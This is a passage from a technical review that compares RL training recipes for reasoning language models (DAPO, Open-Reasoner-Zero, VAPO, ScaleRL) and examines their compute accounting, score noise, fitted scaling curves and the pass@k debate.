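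The reason is the length of the answers. With λ at 0.95, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% for every token between it and the token being updated. Over 100 tokens it falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. In an answer of several thousand tokens, the updates to most tokens would depend almost entirely on the value network's estimates. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of the two settings, training reward at λ = 1 rose quickly and settled near 0.8, while at 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated.

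Open-Reasoner-Zero didn't need DAPO's higher upper clip because it makes only one gradient update from each batch of answers. The model being updated is the same one that wrote the answers, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. DAPO makes 16 updates per batch, and by the later ones the model has moved away from the version that wrote the answers, so clipping can take effect. Open-Reasoner-Zero's success with symmetric clipping is therefore no evidence against DAPO's change. In a side experiment, one update per batch also gave higher training reward than several.

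The value network also partly replaces resampling. If it predicts a 90% chance of success and all the answers are correct, each answer still has an advantage of about 0.1 before normalization. The signal disappears only when the network predicts a 100% chance of success. Hu and colleagues also sample 64 answers per question, so a group with no variation is less likely than with 16.

The training set had about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. After 1,100 steps, the team picked out some 13,000 that the model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts, and trained on those for another 100 steps with a falling learning rate. The final model's scores were close to those of DeepSeek's run on every test they share:

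| Test | DeepSeek's run | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.0 | 55.5 |

Smaller versions scored far lower on AIME 2024, with 17.9 at 7 billion parameters and 3.5 at 1.5 billion. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* independently confirmed the 7-billion result, reporting 19.7 with a standard deviation of 2.9. It also found that the 7-billion model was the only RL-trained model to consistently beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version by a wide margin.

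Hu and colleagues also found that adding a KL term, in either of two common forms, slowed the 7-billion-parameter model's training and lowered its scores. Models trained only on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set soon stopped improving, while larger sets gave higher reward and longer answers. Training on English problems alone worked better than training on a mix of English and Chinese.

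The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy and answer length sometimes jumped after a slower stretch. The 32-billion-parameter model's answer length fluctuated while its reward kept rising. Both patterns make it risky to stop a run just because one curve has flattened.

### VAPO

A month after DAPO, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported ByteDance's own run with a value network on Qwen2.5-32B, which reached 60.4 on AIME 2024 in 5,000 updates. The plain PPO baseline scored only 5, because the model's answers collapsed to a few words with no reasoning. This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues because the two teams meant different things by "plain PPO". ByteDance's baseline set λ to 0.95 and started the value network from a reward model, which badly biased its predictions. VAPO trains the value network for 50 steps before updating the main model, and updates the value network with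 λ at 1. For the main model, λ rises with answer length, from 0.98 at 1,000 tokens to 0.998 at 10,000.

VAPO also uses DAPO's higher clip and token averaging, but it measures each change by removing it from the full recipe. Removing the higher clip lowered the score by 14 points, and removing token averaging lowered it by seven. In DAPO's table, adding the higher clip raised the score by two points and adding token averaging raised it by one. The drops from removing VAPO's seven changes one at a time add up to 123 points, although the full recipe beats the baseline by only 55. The effects of several changes evidently depend on which others are in use, so none of those effects can be given as a single number.

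### Converting steps into answers

DAPO claims to have beaten DeepSeek's run with half the training steps, and Open-Reasoner-Zero claims to have done so with a tenth. The two teams count steps differently, so these figures don't show that Open-Reasoner-Zero is five times as efficient as DAPO. Both teams train on 8,192 answers per rollout step, but DAPO divides them into 16 gradient updates and counts each update as a step, while Open-Reasoner-Zero makes one update to the model and counts that as a step.

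DeepSeek's run took more than 10,000 updates, and DAPO took about half as many. At 512 answers per update, DAPO's roughly 5,000 updates used some 2.6 million answers, while Open-Reasoner-Zero used 9.8 million in 1,200 steps.

| | DeepSeek's run | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero | VAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions × answers per rollout step | 512 × 16 | 512 × 16 | 128 × 64 | 512 × 16 |
| Model updates per rollout step | 16 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
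| Model updates in total | Over 10,000 | About 5,000 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| Answers trained on | Over 5.1 million | 2.6 million | 9.8 million | 2.6 million |
| AIME 2024 | 47 | 50 | 48.1 | 60.4 |

By this count, Open-Reasoner-Zero's "tenth of the steps" required almost twice as many answers as DeepSeek's run. The number of answers matters because generating them usually takes a large share of the compute.

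DAPO's figure excludes the answers it discarded. In the settings that verl published, the model answers 1,536 questions at a time and training uses 512 of them. If the original run used the same settings, it generated at least 24,576 answers per rollout step and at least 7.7 million in total. That total is higher than that of DeepSeek's run and not far below Open-Reasoner-Zero's. DAPO's claim of "half the steps" is accurate for gradient updates but may be wrong for generation.

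Even a full count of answers would measure compute only roughly, because a 15,000-token answer takes far more compute than a 1,000-token one. Value networks also use compute, and Open-Reasoner-Zero updates its value network 12 times per step. The project page for *DAPO* gives the hardware, 128 Nvidia H20 GPUs, but no running time.

The conversion also suggests that DAPO may have overfit because it repeated its problems many times. It trained on 160,000 question groups from 17,000 problems in about 312 rollout steps, or roughly nine groups per problem. Open-Reasoner-Zero's main stage used about 141,000 groups from 129,000 problems, so it used most problems about once.

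### Noise in the scores

DAPO's lead over DeepSeek's run is three points, or about one problem out of 30. Random sampling could produce much of that gap. With 32 attempts at each problem, the standard error from sampling is at most 1.6 points, and with the 16 attempts that Hu and colleagues used, it is at most 2.3. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an unchanged 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 43.8, 47.5 and 42.9 on AIME 2024 with three random seeds, each score averaging eight attempts.

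Test settings also differed. DAPO's evaluation used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 70%. DeepSeek's defaults were a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that, across nine small models, changing the temperature could move accuracy by up to 15 points and changing top-p by up to eight. Running one model on different computer clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by as much as eight points. Larger models may be less sensitive, but nobody has tested these three under identical conditions, and their scores of 47, 48.1 and 50 are too close to rank.

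Training runs also vary, and repeating a 32-billion-parameter run is expensive. ByteDance ran VAPO three times, and each run peaked at a score of 60 to 61. VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO, which ByteDance trained from the same base model and tested with the same settings, is therefore unlikely to be noise. The 20-point gap between ByteDance's plain GRPO run and full DAPO is also unlikely to be noise.

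## What the curves say about returns to more compute

A training curve shows the returns to more compute only if it plots accuracy on problems outside the training set against compute, and the run is long enough for the curve to start flattening. Before then, a run that will level off at 52% can look the same as one that will reach 70%.

None of the four 2025 reports gives all the information needed to measure returns to more compute. Qwen published no curve for QwQ-32B. Moonshot's curves plot results against iterations, which take more compute as answers get longer. The curves for *DAPO* and Open-Reasoner-Zero use training steps instead of compute, and both teams measured accuracy on AIME 2024, which has few problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero also changed its problems and learning rate near the end of training, so the last part of its curve can't show whether gains from the main recipe were leveling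 off.

### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, supplied the missing pieces. Their study, from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems after a supervised warm-up. The team kept 1,000 problems from the same collection out of training and sampled 16 answers to each of them every 100 steps. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to the results:

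$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the accuracy after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting accuracy. $A$ is the ceiling, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ is 1.7, the model has made 76% of its gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 91% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

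The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its largest run and let the run continue to 100,000. The later scores stayed close to the prediction. The fit has a ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1.70. Assuming a starting accuracy of 0.35, doubling compute from 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours adds about eight points, and doubling it from 50,000 to 100,000 adds 1.4.

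Studies of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, usually fit a power law, $R_C = A - D/C^B$, instead. A power law fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that enough compute solves every problem. This ceiling is too high because, against the logarithm of compute, a power law is steepest at the start and then flattens, whereas a sigmoid rises slowly, speeds up and then flattens. A power law that matches the slow start flattens too gently and overshoots later. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74, and only fits restricted to the late part of the run gave the right value. The sigmoid's ceiling was 0.645 with either starting point.

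A ceiling of this kind applies to one model, one training set and one recipe, and it describes performance on problems like those in training. Some runs with small batches kept improving on the 1,000 held-out problems after they had stalled on outside benchmarks. Some runs also never follow a sigmoid curve. The team's initial recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were exceeding the length limit. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also had unstable runs and used the best score before the collapse as the ceiling.

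### A test of length budgets

Khatri and colleagues also trained the same model on the same problems with length budgets of about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens. The fitted values are:

| Budget | $A$ | $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |

With an assumed starting accuracy of 0.35 for both, the formula gives these accuracies:

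| Compute (GPU-hours) | 14,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 31,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The curves cross a little above 31,000 GPU-hours, so a team that stopped at 5,000 would conclude that the long budget was a bad idea. The crossing point depends on the assumed starting accuracy, moving to about 40,000 GPU-hours at 0.20 and about 24,000 at 0.45.

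This is better evidence for Moonshot's claim about long answers than Moonshot's own plot, because only the budget was deliberately changed and GPU-hours already include the extra compute used to generate longer answers. But the benefit is much smaller than Moonshot's slope might suggest. An extra 18,000 tokens of budget raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, or about 0.2 points per 1,000 tokens, compared with 3.4 points per 1,000 in Moonshot's plot. The two figures use different tests, and a budget isn't an average length, but the gap is so large that most of Moonshot's slope probably came from the later models' extra training.

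The difference in ceilings isn't far above the noise either. Across three repeats of the 14,000-token run, ceilings varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as meaningless. Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 also produced a ceiling of 0.645, without a longer budget.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from length. On a 104-billion-parameter model, answers were nearly twice as long with a 32,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one, but the reward was barely higher. They attribute this to a loss that favors long answers, since the model also wrote more on problems it already solved. Alternatively, the comparison may have ended before the curves would have crossed. Yeo and colleagues suspected something similar when they compared windows.

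### Where the recipes disagree

ScaleRL, the recipe Khatri and colleagues settled on, combines existing methods. The processors that generate answers receive each new version of the model as soon as it is ready, even in the middle of an answer. The final layer runs at 32-bit precision so that the generating and training software compute more similar token probabilities. Later passes skip problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time. The loss, CISPO, comes from the Chinese company MiniMax. It caps the weight of tokens that DAPO's clipping would drop from the update, so those tokens still contribute.

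Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO in the team's initial recipe raised the ceiling substantially. Putting DAPO's loss back into the finished ScaleRL recipe left the ceiling within the margin of error and mainly reduced efficiency, with $B$ falling from 2.01 to 1.77. Other parts of ScaleRL evidently fix most of the problem with DAPO's loss. Numerical precision is a good candidate, because the 32-bit layer raised the initial recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 but made little difference to the finished recipe.

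DAPO's loss remains sensitive to its upper clipping limit. As Khatri and colleagues raised the limit, the accuracy at which training levelled off rose to a peak and then fell, so a poor setting lowers final accuracy as well as slowing training. CISPO performed about the same across a range of limits.

The ScaleRL team also tested its own version of the full DAPO recipe, which leveled off below ScaleRL. This version left out DAPO's refilling of batches, which had stalled some of the team's processors. Instead, they generated a larger batch of 1,280 answers and dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. This left more than the 768 answers ScaleRL used, so they argue that DAPO had a slight advantage if anything. That is a fair point about the amount of signal in each update, but refilling gave the largest single gain in DAPO's own table. The comparison is therefore a better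 test of DAPO's loss and clipping than of the system ByteDance published.

Tang and colleagues compared losses on a base model without any warm-up and found that CISPO learned fastest and was the least stable, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. The different starting points may explain why Khatri and colleagues found CISPO so dependable. In a base model, useful reasoning tokens start with very low probabilities, so training has to change them more. Tang and colleagues also needed a KL penalty in this first stage because the reward crashed without it, whereas DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero did not use one.

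Khatri and colleagues interrupted long answers with a phrase telling the model that time was up and that it should give its final answer, whereas Moonshot and ByteDance penalized long answers. Replacing the interruptions with a DAPO-style penalty brought no improvement in 16,000 GPU-hours of training. This test compared two ways of limiting length, so a penalty could still be better than no control. Some control does seem necessary, because at a batch size of 768, training usually became unstable once 10 to 15% of answers reached the length limit.

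ByteDance found that a slow rise in entropy helped, but in Khatri and colleagues' experiments entropy fell in every run, including the best ones. Their runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had almost identical entropy at each step, yet the larger batch did much better on outside tests. Entropy therefore can't predict how well a healthy run will do. A sudden collapse in entropy is still worth watching for, because one accompanied the crash that Tang and colleagues saw when training without the KL penalty.

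When Khatri and colleagues reversed ScaleRL's choices one at a time, the ceilings all stayed within about 0.02 of each other. Changing the model had a bigger effect. Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that activates 17 billion parameters per token, had a ceiling of 0.710 and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the compute. Algorithm details seem to matter most for making a run stable. After that, the starting model, batch size and length budget have more influence on its final performance.

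*Ring-Zero* supports the same conclusion at a much larger scale. Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while their 104-billion-parameter model reached 71.7% after 5,200. They describe this as a higher ceiling, but they fitted no curve, and each step of the larger model uses far more compute. Anyone who wants a good smaller model may find another result more useful. Training the smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers brought it to 86.2%, about 15 points higher than its own RL had.

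Returns to RL compute also depend on the amount of pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess games and then applied RL on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL and improved faster. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for RL grew from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. A similar pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, though the exact shares may not carry over from chess.

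### New ability or greater reliability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current RL methods mostly make a model more reliable at what it can already do. It compares models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. RL-trained models score higher when k is 1, but base models catch up or overtake them when k is large. The base models could also already produce the reasoning found in the RL-trained models' answers.

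Suppose a base model solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts. Its pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds, is then already about 95%. If RL raises the success rate to 90%, pass@1 rises by almost 90 points but pass@1024 rises by only about five. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this pattern to RL getting no signal from problems the model never solves, which are the ones that would extend its abilities.

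Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), using longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours, and it found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

Both patterns appear in a later study by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem:

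| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

The drop on AIME 2024 comes from two problems. In 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved one three times and the other once, which is far too few successes to show that the model lost an ability. The gain on BoxNet is more substantial, and the base model rarely succeeded there. This result fits ProRL's claim better than the one made by Yue and colleagues.

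It still doesn't prove that RL created anything new, because raising a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 would look the same. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) has a similar limitation. It found that RL made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but the base model would probably have solved a few of them in another 256. A stronger result is that training only on problems the model had failed eight times out of eight raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower pass@256.

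*Ring-Zero* may reconcile some of these findings. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. This suggests that compute spent late in a run mainly improves reliability, which matters much more to someone who will use a single answer than to someone who can check a thousand. Shen and colleagues saw both effects in chess. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened moves the model already preferred, and on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent.

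Three of the four 2025 runs started from Qwen2.5, which complicates the dispute because some Qwen2.5 models improve on mathematics tests even when the rewards during training are random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model already had. One possible source is test problems in the pretraining data, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such contamination has made some RL results unreliable. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that conflicting findings about RL often reflect how well the base model already suits the task. The random-reward results make it risky to assume that another family of models would gain as much from the same compute, though they don't explain a gap between two recipes tested on the same base model,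 such as DAPO's 20 points over plain GRPO.

### How far ahead a fit can predict

Few teams can afford a run that goes well past the bend in the curve, so Shen and colleagues fitted a log-linear law instead of estimating a ceiling. Under this law, each doubling of compute adds the same number of accuracy points. That must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but over a short range a sigmoid is almost a straight line when compute is plotted on a log scale.

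Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws by fitting both to the first 200 steps of two runs, one trained on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The laws were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterward, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the mixed run leveled off on several tests, as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were more accurate on mathematics tests than on coding and planning. In the fitted range, doubling compute added about four points on AIME 2024 in the mathematics run and six to seven in the mixed run.

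A model can improve at mathematics while getting worse at other tasks. The mathematics run lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 66.2 to 59.6. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found negligible transfer from mathematics to other domains.

A fitted ceiling is more reliable when the run's curve has clearly begun to flatten. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) used the same sigmoid, and deleting the last 30% of the data lowered its estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. Cheng and colleagues' shorter runs gave much less certain estimates. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the estimated ceiling was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. The model had already reached 36.7%, so it could have just over 1 point left to gain or almost 12.
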